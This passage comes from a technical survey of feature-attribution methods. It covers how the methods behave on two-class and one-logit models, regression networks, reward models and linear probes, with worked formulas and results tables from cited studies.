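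They also measured what share of each map fell in the region where they expected the evidence, such as the forehead for baldness. They did this for a network trained on the raw data and for one trained with extra weight on each attribute's rarer label.

| Attribute | Faces labelled yes | Raw data: yes verdicts | Raw data: no verdicts | Reweighted: yes verdicts | Reweighted: no verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
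| Smiling | 48% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Bald | 2.3% | 0.74 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Young | 78% | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

With the raw data, the maps for the more common label were often empty or highlighted the corners of the picture. For "young", the common label is "yes", and it has the weaker maps, so the effect seems to depend on how common a label is and not only on whether it means that something is present. The network was still very accurate on common labels. For example, it called only 0.5% of non-bald faces bald.

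Zhang, Bieri and Günther infer that the network predicted the more common class, "not bald", mostly through the constant $b$ in its logit, and that the corners, which never contain anything useful, had come to act as a second constant. So "not bald" was the default prediction, like "dog" in the biased EfficientNet.

This changed when training was reweighted so that each bald face counted about 42 times as much as any other face. The network's miss rate for bald faces fell from 19% to 2.5%, its false alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 3.2%, and the maps for "not bald" had 43% of their total in the expected region. Since the question and the pictures stayed the same, the balance of labels in training can determine whether a verdict has evidence that a map can show. A harm monitor trained on ordinary traffic, in which nearly all messages are harmless, could easily end up like the network trained on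 raw data.

These results are less certain than those from planted features, because the expected regions are the researchers' guesses about what a sensible network would use. The role of the corners is also inferred from the maps, and covering the corners to see whether the classification changes would test it more directly. The results also depend on the attribution method. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients and activations position by position instead of averaging the gradients first, put 14% of its maps for "not bald" in the expected region, compared with 0.1% for Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's averaging is part of the reason its maps left that region nearly empty.

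### Apples, oranges and generated baselines

A counterexample from the other class is a natural baseline for a two-class model, but photographs rarely come in matched pairs. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, train an image generator to produce the missing partner. For an input $x$ and a target class $t$, they look for the picture

$$B_t(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde x} \big( \lVert x - \tilde x \rVert - \log R(\tilde x) - \log S_t(\tilde x) \big)$$

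where $R(\tilde x)$ is the probability that the picture is realistic and $S_t(\tilde x)$ is the classifier's own probability for class $t$. The baseline should thus be close to the input, look real and belong to the other class according to the model under study.

They tried this on a classifier that separates apples from oranges. Both fruits are round, so they expected a good map to highlight the colored surface and ignore the outline. With an all-black or maximum-brightness baseline, the maps often highlighted the background. With a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, the maps mostly highlighted edges, which would suggest that the classifier relies on shape. With generated baselines, the maps highlighted the whole fruit and almost none of the background.

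This is encouraging for two-class models, but Shih and colleagues judged the maps by eye and assumed that the classifier used color. Their test with a known right answer used a many-class task in which objects were pasted onto background scenes and each combination was a class. If two classes share the object and differ in the scene, an explanation of why the model chose one over the other should highlight the scene. They divided the average attribution per pixel in the shared part by the average in the part that differs. A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means the attribution favors neither part.

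| Baseline for integrated gradients | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All-black picture | 0.71 | 2.44 |
| Random pictures of the other class | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Generated counterexample | 0.46 | 1.03 |

The black baseline caused a serious error when the scene mattered, giving the irrelevant object more than twice as much attribution per pixel. The generated baseline removed this error but did no better than a map that spreads attribution evenly. Most of the improvement came simply from using pictures of the other class, since randomly chosen ones did almost as well here.

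A generated baseline can also produce a degenerate explanation, because integrated gradients can only highlight what the generator changed. A generator that has learned how apples differ from oranges will recolor only the fruit, so the map will highlight the fruit regardless of which features the classifier uses.

An experiment on handwritten digits by Shih and colleagues supports this. They replaced a classifier's weights with random values, one layer after another. When the baselines came from a generator that had learned from that classifier, with the classifier's weights held fixed, the attribution maps changed as they should. When the generator had been trained independently of the classifier, the maps hardly changed and reflected what the generator had learned about digits. The two generators' baselines had looked similar before the weights were randomized.

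The same thing could happen with text. If a language model rewrites a deceptive answer as an honest one, the edits it chooses determine which words can get any attribution. Scrambling the monitor's weights while keeping the edits fixed would show how much of the explanation depends on the monitor.

### What the methods could do with many classes

Many attribution methods already fail on models with 1,000 classes, and when one of these methods also produces poor maps from a two-class model, that is not evidence of a transfer problem. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau report that most methods in the Grad-CAM family can give high scores to parts of an image that the model has no access to. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained their own networks and concluded that features score highly because they stand out, not because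 they are informative about the label.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tests whether attribution maps depend on the class they are supposed to explain. For each correctly classified image, it compares the top 5% of pixels in the map for the most probable class with the top 5% in the map for the second most probable class. Two unrelated selections of that size would share about 5% of their pixels. The paper sets a much more lenient standard, in which a method passes if the typical overlap is significantly below 50%.

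Grad-CAM failed on three of four networks trained on ImageNet. It passed on DenseNet when applied to the last convolutional layer, but failed when applied to the normalization layer after it. Whether Grad-CAM works on a given network can therefore depend on the choice of layer, which many users leave at its default.

Their remedy, also called CASE, looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class $u$. It averages their gradients into a vector $\bar\gamma$ and removes that direction from the target's gradient $\gamma_u$:

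$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\gamma_u \cdot \bar\gamma}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2} \, \bar\gamma$$

CASE passed the test on all four networks. On DenseNet and ResNet, its top pixels affected the network's confidence about as much as those of the other methods, but on VGG two other methods found pixels that affected it more.

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trace unspecific maps mainly to the use of a single logit as the target, and they too compare classes. The first version of the paper, *Now you see me!* (2025), makes a map $H_k$ for every class $k$ in some set $K$ and applies a softmax at each pixel:

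$$M_c = \frac{e^{H_c / t}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{H_k / t}}, \qquad t = 0.1$$

A pixel stays in the map for class $c$ only if $M_c$ exceeds $1/|K|$ by more than 0.01, and its attribution then becomes $H_c M_c$. If there are four classes and the pixel's attribution is 0.3 for each, $M_c$ is exactly 0.25 and the pixel is removed. If the attributions are 0.5 for the target and 0.2 for each of the others, $M_c$ is 0.87 and the pixel keeps most of its attribution.

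To test this, they arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the map for each class fell on the photograph of that class. An even spread would give a share of 0.25. On a ResNet-50 network, the share rose from 0.72 to 0.91 for Grad-CAM and from 0.42 to 0.58 for integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation, which traces edges, improved most, from 0.35 to 0.89, so the differences between its maps for different classes evidently contain useful information. The version of *Hidden in Plain Sight* presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 covers 18 attribution methods and 7 architectures, with improvements of up to twofold.

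### What these remedies lose with one rival class or none

Both remedies need maps of rival classes that contain information of their own, and a monitor with a single logit has no such maps. In the softmax procedure, if $K$ contains only one class, $M_c$ is 1 at every pixel. This doesn't exceed the threshold $1/|K| = 1$, so the procedure deletes the whole map.

One could treat $-z$ as the score of the rival class. The rival's map is then the original with its signs reversed, and the formula becomes $M_c = \sigma(2H_c/t) = \sigma(20 H_c)$. It keeps every pixel with an attribution above 0.002, nearly unchanged if the attribution is large, and removes every negative pixel. The result depends only on the original map, and the procedure just removes the evidence against the verdict. CASE does worse because the rival's gradient points in exactly the opposite direction, so removing that direction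 leaves nothing.

Williamson and colleagues knew that parallel gradients would produce an empty map and looked for such cases, but found none among 4,774 maps. Their networks had many classes, so the three confused classes didn't have to be the opposite of the target. A one-logit monitor has only the target and its opposite, so the map would be empty every time.

CASE would produce a map for a monitor with two logits and a softmax, but the map would be misleading. Suppose the monitor uses two features, and the gradients of its logits are (3, 1) for "deceptive" and (−3, −1) for "honest". Because these are exact opposites, CASE returns an empty map. If we add the same function, with gradient (0, 1), to both logits, their gradients become (3, 2) and (−3, 0). The monitor's verdicts stay the same, but CASE now returns (0, 2), which highlights only the second feature.

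The map now highlights only the second feature, even though the first has three times as much influence on the verdict. The whole map comes from the shared term, which the labels do not determine. In the last layer, that term is mostly left over from the random initial weights, because each training step on the softmax loss changes the two classes' weights by equal and opposite amounts. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives (6, 2) both before and after the change, so this difference is the better choice for two classes.

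The objection to using logits as attribution targets doesn't apply to a model with only one logit, because there are no other logits for it to share a term with. The comparison has to be with a second input instead, such as another response to the same prompt.

### Networks that predict a number

Reward models resemble regression networks more than classifiers, and climate researchers have tested attribution on regression networks in some detail. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a small network on simulated maps of the Earth's temperature. The network takes the map for one year and estimates the average global temperature with random year-to-year variation removed. Its typical error is 0.07°C. The researchers then explained one prediction, 15.4°C for a simulated 2022, using four different baselines.

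| Baseline | Prediction for the baseline | Total to attribute | Where most of the attribution falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55° south and 55° north |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Land and midlatitude oceans |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe |

The Himalayas were among the most important regions with a nineteenth-century baseline, but not with a map of zeros as the baseline. For each baseline, integrated gradients and a fast approximation of Shapley values gave almost identical attribution maps, so the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method. Mamalakis and colleagues note that two methods can appear to disagree only because they use different baselines.

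The experiment has no known right answer, but it helps check whether an attribution map only shows where the input and the baseline differ. In the simulated 2025, the tropical Pacific was in a strong El Niño, a temporary warming that the network should ignore. That region got little attribution even though the 2022 and 2025 maps differ greatly there. The polar regions also got little attribution when the baseline was the nineteenth century, even though they had warmed a lot since then. In both cases, the attributions depended on what the network had learned.

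Mamalakis and colleagues think a classifier needs only one baseline, an input that favors no class, because the classes already supply the comparison. That advice doesn't help with a reward model, which has no classes.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, come closer to a known answer. They use the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from 1963 that became the standard example of chaos:

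$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3} z$$

They trained a network to predict the three variables 0.25 time units ahead, which it does almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$), and explained its three outputs one at a time. Because the equations are known, they could calculate how much a small change in each variable really affects each variable later on. Call this true sensitivity $T_{ji}$, for the effect of variable $i$ on the later value of variable $j$. Putting it in place of the network's gradient in the usual formulas gives a reference for each family of methods, with $s_i$ for the current value of variable $i$ and $s'_i$ for its baseline:

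| Methods | Reference calculated from the equations |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $T_{ji}$ |
| Gradient times input, LRP | $s_i \, T_{ji}$ |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | $(s_i - s'_i)$ times the average of $T_{ji}$ along the path from the baseline |

The methods agreed well with the reference for their own family and much less well with the others. Against their own family's reference, they got the sign of an influence right in 90% to 100% of cases, and the sizes of their attributions correlated with the reference at 0.86 to 0.99, excluding one version of LRP. Against another family's reference, they still got the sign right in 65% to 76% of cases, but the correlation of the sizes dropped to between 0.19 and 0.33.

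So the formulas carry over to networks that predict a number. A gradient and an integrated gradient that disagree about a reward may both be correct, because they measure different things. Comparing only signs would miss most of the disagreement. Ignoring the signs also hides some of it. Higgs and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the gradient and the methods of the second family when they kept the signs, but it reached 0.35 when they compared only sizes.

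These references describe the Lorenz equations, not the network, so an attribution method can agree poorly with them because it faithfully reflects a network that has learned something different. Higgs and colleagues think this happened in the calm regions of the system, where the network's forecasts were most accurate but its attributions agreed least with the references. Small errors hardly grow in those regions, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still predict well. A reward model might similarly be accurate on preference pairs but favor responses for the wrong reasons.

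The LRP rule that did poorly, $\alpha_1\beta_0$, passes back only positive contributions. Its correlation with gradient times input was 0.68, compared with 0.95 for two other LRP rules. Higgs and colleagues accept that it can be useful for classifiers, where people often want to see only the evidence for the predicted class. They warn against it in most regression problems because it discards the opposing evidence, and a predicted quantity is usually a balance of influences in both directions.

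A reward also combines positive and negative contributions. Suppose that a helpful explanation adds 5 to a reply's reward and an insult subtracts 3, for a total of 2. The standard LRP rule assigns 5 to the explanation and −3 to the insult, while the positive-only rule assigns them 2 and 0. The positive-only attributions still add up to the reward, so a completeness check would not reveal that the insult's effect is missing.

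## Tests on reward models: interventions and use in training

Researchers computed attributions for learned rewards before the current reward models existed. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud and colleagues applied saliency maps and occlusion, which removes one part of the input at a time, to rewards learned by neural networks. When Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert wrote *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), they knew of no other attempt to interpret rewards learned by deep networks.

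Their own method shows people two courses of action and the reward for each, such as a car that drives straight for 4 points and one that swerves for 2. To measure how informative such pairs are, they trained a second network on pairs from a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people. After training, the second network predicted rewards for behavior it had not seen better than before, but still imperfectly.

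### An exact split of the reward

Nadaf applied the reward-lens library to two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, both Llama networks with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The reward is therefore the sum of a constant $b$ and 65 terms of the form $w \cdot h_c$, one for the embedding and one for each of the 64 attention and MLP parts.

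Computing all the terms for a preference pair takes about 10 seconds on one graphics processor. Patching the 64 parts one by one takes about half an hour, so a fast attribution that predicted the patching results would be very useful.

The split is exact only if the weight vector absorbs the network's final normalization. In a Llama network, this step divides the activation vector by its overall size $s(h)$ and multiplies each activation by a learned weight $g_j$. The actual reward is therefore

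$$r = \frac{1}{s(h)} \sum_c (w \odot g) \cdot h_c + b$$

where $c$ runs over the embedding and the 64 parts, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The size $s(h)$ depends on all the parts together, so enlarging one part also shrinks the contributions of the others. Nadaf uses $w$ without this correction and considers the resulting inconsistency small.

The attributions varied little between pairs. In every category, from helpfulness to safety, the last MLP was among the top ten parts for at least 192 of 200 pairs. On Skywork, the most important parts were nearly the same across categories. Nadaf interprets this to mean that the model uses one mechanism for all its preferences, which may be right. But because the list of parts hardly changes between a safety question and a coding question, it can't explain much about why a particular response won.

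The method may also favor late layers. On Skywork, the gap between the two responses, measured along $w$, reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. Earlier layers might already represent the preference in a direction that measuring along $w$ misses, and later layers might convert it to the direction of $w$.

### Attribution against patching

For the first pair in each of three categories, Nadaf copied each part's activations from the rejected response's run into the preferred response's run. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a part's attribution and the size of its patching effect. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings.

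| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward points. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention part (6.09). The late MLPs had patching effects close to zero. On the correctness pair, attention parts in the middle of the network had the largest effects.

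Nadaf believes the disagreement is sharper in reward models than in ordinary language models, and suggests that a scalar output leaves more room for redundant pathways to compensate when a patch disables one of them. If so, attribution would transfer badly to reward models because they have only one output.

There are two reasons to doubt this. The experiment did not include a matched language model, so it can't show that the gap is wider in reward models. Attribution in a language model also targets a single number. To explain why the model gives one next token a higher probability than another, an analyst uses the difference between their logits, $(u_1 - u_2) \cdot h$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the output weights of the two tokens. This has the same form as $w \cdot h$. Training for one output might still create more redundancy than training for a whole vocabulary, but testing that would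 require the same comparison on the language model that the reward model was built from.

A negative correlation can also arise without redundancy. Suppose an early part writes a signal that $w$ doesn't read, and two later parts use it to add 3 and 2 points to the reward.

| Part | Attribution | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Early part | 0 | 5 |
| First later part | 3 | 3 |
| Second later part | 2 | 2 |

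The rank correlation is −0.5. The attribution leaves out indirect effects that patching includes. Any deep network that computes its answer in stages can show this pattern, however many outputs it has.

Compensation can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalization and the output weights come after it. If 5.60 is its share of the difference between the two responses, copying its output at the final token has to change $w \cdot h$ by 5.60. The effect could be near zero because 5.60 is the MLP's contribution to the preferred response alone, and it contributes about as much to the rejected one. It could also be near zero because the patch never reached the final token. The library copies activations position by position and stops where the shorter text ends. If the rejected response is shorter, the preferred response keeps its own activation at the final token, where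 the model reads the reward, so patching the last MLP doesn't change the reward.

The large effects of the early layers are also hard to interpret. The first MLP's output depends heavily on which word is at each position, so replacing it throughout the text is close to replacing the input. Fully swapping one response for the other would change the reward by the gap between their scores, which averaged 6.4 points for helpfulness pairs, but the patch changed it by 30.31 points. The patched network was probably processing a mixture unlike any real text, with words from two responses matched only by position. The library includes a check for such unnatural activations, which would be worth applying here.

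Six comparisons are also very few. Three of the six correlations have p-values below 0.05, and all three are negative, but the p-values are calculated as if 64 parts of one network were independent observations. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation is 0.42 but the rank correlation is 0.125. ArmoRM computes 19 scores and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single vector $w$. The library uses the average of the 19 vectors instead, and the ArmoRM results apply to that average.

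The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the size of $w \cdot h_c$ poorly predicts the effect of changing part $c$, so anyone making a causal claim should use patching. Whether reward models are worse than language models in this respect remains open. A better test would use many pairs of equal length and an attribution that includes indirect effects.

### A test that may be unable to fail

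The library's other intervention gave much better agreement. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, from pairs of texts that differ in the concept. Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $v$ to Skywork's activations changed the reward almost perfectly linearly. The direction for agreement, which aligned most closely with $w$ (a cosine of 0.340), had a slope of 1.002 reward points per unit of $\alpha$.

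Across all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment. A nearly constant ratio is expected if $v$ reaches the output weights unchanged, because the reward then rises by $\alpha \, w \cdot v$, which is proportional to the alignment by definition. In that case, the test repeats the attribution formula and could not have contradicted it.

It is also doubtful that the directions represent the concepts they are named after. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both directions raised Skywork's reward by similar amounts. When Nadaf gave the model two pairs of real texts that differed in confidence, it scored the hedged versions higher. Two pairs are weak evidence, but the conflict suggests that the "confidence" direction contains something other than confidence.

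### Explaining a preference by editing the response

Editing the text avoids unnatural activations, provides a realistic baseline and cancels the prompt-dependent shift.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use 15 attributes, including correctness, politeness and length. For each attribute, GPT-4o marks the relevant words in a response, then rewrites the text around them to make the preferred response worse in that respect or the rejected one better. If the reward model's preference flips, the attribute was important to that preference. Edits that don't flip the preference show which changes it is robust to.

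They tested this on three small reward models. For 69% of comparisons about harmlessness and 80% of those about helpfulness, they found edits to both responses that flipped the preference. They found such edits for only 33% of comparisons in HelpSteer2, which has longer responses. Other ways of generating edits succeeded in at most 26% of cases on any dataset.

One result comes close to a test with a known answer, because only one of the three models had seen the harmlessness data in training. On those data, its preferences were the most sensitive to edits that made a good response harmful. The edits also revealed faults in this model. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, it correctly preferred the response that avoided helping, but its reward for that response increased when an edit made the response disrespectful or factually wrong.

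Flip rates, unlike attributions in reward points, depend on the reward gap between the two responses. An edit that lowers the preferred response's reward by 1 flips a preference with a gap of 0.5 but not one with a gap of 3, so the same sensitivity can look strong on close comparisons and weak on clear ones. Tests that use a fixed list of attributes also miss any preference that isn't on the list.

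*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to read two responses and name, in its own words rather than from a list, behaviors that the reward model might be rewarding. An editor model then added each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the first edit raised the reward and the second lowered it. Further training used the explanations that passed as preferred examples and an equal number that failed as rejected ones.

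The results below are for a reward model called FsfairX. They cover 300 new response pairs with three explanations each.

| Source of the explanations | Adding raises reward | Removing lowers reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
| Explainer before reward feedback | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% |
| Explainer after reward feedback | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |

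The feedback clearly helped, since the same small model did slightly worse than GPT-4o before it and much better afterwards. It is less clear how good 48.44% is. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, 25% of explanations would pass both tests. If each behavior instead had a consistent effect, with half of all behaviors raising the reward and half lowering it, randomly named behaviors would pass both tests 50% of the time. A control with randomly named behaviors would show where chance lies between these two figures.

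The test also measures only the direction of the change. In one example from He and colleagues, a user asks why waves are always on land, and according to the explanation, the better response invites the user to specify the type of wave. Removing that invitation lowered the reward from 4.625 to 4.312. This counts as a success, although the drop is less than 4% of the 8.8-point gap between the two responses. Adding an invitation to the worse response raised its reward by 2.5 points, but the edit also replaced a strange question about water waves on the moon, and deleting that question may have caused the increase.

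A more practical test is whether the explanations help repair a reward model. In cases where the model disagreed with human preferences, He and colleagues looked for behaviors that passed both tests, such as padding an answer or using grander language. They inserted these behaviors into rejected responses and trained the model to keep rejecting those responses. On a benchmark of responses designed to exploit reward models, the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so the discovered behaviors account for about 3 points of the gain. The advantage over ordinary data was 2.5 points on a second reward model and 0.4 on a third.

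### Turning a reward into token rewards

Developers can also use attributions as a training signal. A reward for a whole response doesn't show which tokens deserve the credit, but an attribution can estimate how much each token contributed. If these estimates are informative, a language model trained with per-token credit should learn faster.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, do this for mathematical reasoning with a method called P2T. They start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Let $E$ be the embeddings of the text and $R(E)$ the score of a step. The influence of token $i$ is the change in score when a null token, with embedding $e_\varnothing$, takes its place:

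$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

Computing this directly requires one run of the reward model per token. A first-order Taylor approximation treats the reward as a straight line between the two embeddings:

$$R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx R(E) + \nabla_{e_i} R(E) \cdot (e_\varnothing - e_i)$$

Substituting this into the definition gives

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E) \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

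One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all tokens. With an all-zero null embedding, the estimate is gradient times input. This estimate uses the gradient only at the actual text, so saturation can distort it, as in the monitor with two redundant signs of deception.

P2T avoids part of this problem by using only relative influence within a step. Each token's reward is

$$R_i = R_s + \eta \, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

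where $R_s$ is the score of the step and $\eta$ is 0.5. If the score comes from a sigmoid, the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks every token's gradient equally and cancels in $w_i$. It then makes no difference whether the target is the probability or the logit. Saturation inside the network doesn't cancel, because it can affect some tokens more than others.

The training experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math, and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

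| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 48.0% |
| The same plus step scores, equal for all tokens in a step | 50.6% |
| P2T, null token: end-of-turn token | 50.3% |
| P2T, null token: all-zero vector | 51.4% |
| P2T, null token: average of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| P2T, null token: padding token | 53.8% |

The choice of baseline made a difference of 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that the best version gained from dividing credit among tokens. With the worst baseline, attribution did no better than giving every token in a step the same reward. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the benchmarks include contests with only 30 problems. Still, the baseline mattered more here than in the tests on the psychological text model, where attribution ranked words about equally well with different baselines.

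Wu and colleagues explain the order by how neutral each null token is. The end-of-turn token marks a response as complete, so inserting it adds information relevant to judging solutions. The zero vector and the vocabulary average do not correspond to any text the reward model has processed. The padding token is a real token that also separates documents in the model's original training data, but it almost never appears inside a solution. This advantage may not carry over to a reward model with a different padding token.

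### Better training without the signs

P2T discards the sign of each token's influence, so a token that lowered a step's score can get a higher reward than one that raised it. For example, if a step has a score of 0.8 and its three tokens have influences of 3, −2 and 1, their rewards are 1.00, 0.93 and 0.87.

Wu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the signs, which would give the middle token 0.67. Average accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.6%, and they suspect this is because the positive and negative terms within a step are out of balance. Dropping the signs therefore produced a model that was better at math, even though it removes information about why the reward model gave its score. The useful information may be which tokens matter, such as the numbers and operations in a calculation, rather than whether they helped.

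Replacing the best process reward model with either of two others made a similar difference, with average accuracies of 52.4% and 50.0%. Changing the reward model also changes the step scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attributions.

### Shapley values as rewards

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a response's reward among its parts, which are tokens in short responses, phrases in longer ones and sentences in the longest. The reward model scores versions of the response with some parts blanked out. To limit the number of versions, the method groups neighboring parts and mostly adds or removes whole groups.

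SCAR sets the value of the empty response to 0, whatever score the reward model would give it, and this can change the signs of the credits. If the model would score the empty response $b_0$, each of the $N$ players receives an extra $b_0/N$, because each comes first in one out of $N$ orders. For example, suppose the reward model scored every response to a prompt 5 points higher, a shift that no preference data can rule out. With ten phrases as players, each credit would rise by 0.5, so a credit of −0.3 would become 0.2. Using the model's score for the empty response as the baseline would avoid this.

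The experiments include a control that divides the reward equally among all tokens. The table shows the average reward on new prompts after training.

| Task | Whole reward at the end | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

For movie reviews, splitting the reward equally achieved about a third of SCAR's improvement, so some of the benefit came from giving rewards earlier. An equal split barely helped with summaries and made helpful answers worse, so the Shapley values must contain useful information about the text. Language model judges also preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons, and its helpful answers in 56.3%.

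Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, got weaker results with a similar idea. They used SHAP and LIME, which masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. They compared both with attention-based credit, which divides the reward according to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. In the last two rows, an automatic search chose how much weight to give each signal. Win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning.

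| Training signal | Helpfulness data: reward | Win rate | UltraFeedback data: reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reward at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

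Without tuning, SHAP gave no higher reward than ordinary training on the helpfulness data and a lower win rate on UltraFeedback. The tuned combination of SHAP and LIME had the highest rewards and win rates in the table. But adding attention to it made the results worse, even though the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues attribute this to the search being too short, at only 25 trials. Noise from such a short search could also have helped the winning combination.

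For helpful answers, both studies trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model with the same reward model, so the difference between them may come from how they use the Shapley values. SCAR keeps negative credits, while Koo and colleagues pass the token scores through a softmax and multiply the resulting shares by the reward. Scores of 2, 0 and −2, for example, become shares of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The most helpful token then gets 2.6 if the reward is 3, but −2.6, the heaviest penalty, if the reward is −3. Since a reward has no natural zero, its sign is partly arbitrary, so the softmax method may sometimes punish the tokens that the attribution identified as helpful.

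### Why better training is indirect evidence

Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR doesn't change which language model is optimal, because the token rewards for a response always add up to the original reward. The same proof would work if the total were divided among the tokens at random, so it doesn't show that SCAR gives credit to the right tokens.

Dividing the reward among tokens can help training find a good model more quickly and reliably, and it can do so in many ways besides identifying what the reward model relies on. Giving each token an equal share helped with movie reviews. Attention weights helped on both of Koo and colleagues' datasets, although high attention to a token need not mean that the token influenced the score. P2T did better without signs. It also adds each token's reward directly to that token's update, so the proof for SCAR doesn't cover it, and some of its benefit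 could come from changing the goal of training.

The null-token comparison is more informative because only the baseline changes. It shows that accuracy depends on which tokens get the credit. To test whether the padding baseline also gives the most faithful attributions, one would have to replace each token with a plausible alternative and compare the actual change in score with the estimate. Another useful control would be to shuffle the weights $w_i$ among the tokens of a step. If accuracy stayed at 53.8%, the gain would come from the uneven rewards rather than the attributions.

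### Credit on the final token

If we compute attributions for the last layer's activations, the final token gets all the credit whatever the response contains. The model computes the reward from that position alone, so the gradient at every other position is zero. These attributions satisfy completeness but don't show which words affected the reward. Attributions at the input embeddings can be spread across the words, because information from every word can still reach the final position.

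There is little evidence on what does happen. Cao and colleagues report that attention-based credit tends to be concentrated near the end of a response. In their example, a positive movie review, the closing full stop gets much of the credit and important earlier words get almost none. SCAR gives 4.0 points to "moving", 2.2 to "powerful", 0.8 to the full stop and nothing to the marker that ends the text. In an example from Koo and colleagues, by contrast, almost all the methods still put weight on the final token. Koo and colleagues suspect this is because training adjusts the reward model through that token.

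Both observations could be correct, since the methods differ in how they remove words. Masking the end marker moves the score readout to a token never used for this purpose, so the score may change sharply for reasons unrelated to the response. Keeping the end marker in every altered version would remove this effect, and averaging the final token's share over a few hundred responses would show how much of the concentration remains.

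## Tests on probes: does attribution find the features that matter?

Any attribution method is exact when it attributes a linear probe's score to the probe's input activations. It is harder to trace the score back to words, or to tell whether the features behind the score also drive the model's behavior.

### Why every method agrees on a linear probe

The probe's logit is $z = w \cdot h + b$, and its derivative with respect to activation $h_j$ is $w_j$ for every input. Integrated gradients averages this constant along the path from the baseline $h'$:

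$$\phi_j = (h_j - h'_j)\int_0^1 w_j \, d\alpha = w_j (h_j - h'_j)$$

Gradient times input, measured from the same baseline, also gives $w_j(h_j - h'_j)$. Replacing $h_j$ with $h'_j$ lowers the logit by the same amount. SHAP fills in missing activations from a background sample, in which activation $j$ has the average $\mu_j$. Adding $h_j$ then changes the average logit by $w_j(h_j - \mu_j)$, whichever activations are already present, so this is the Shapley value. If the baseline is the background mean, all four methods give identical attributions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves the same equivalence for a zero baseline.

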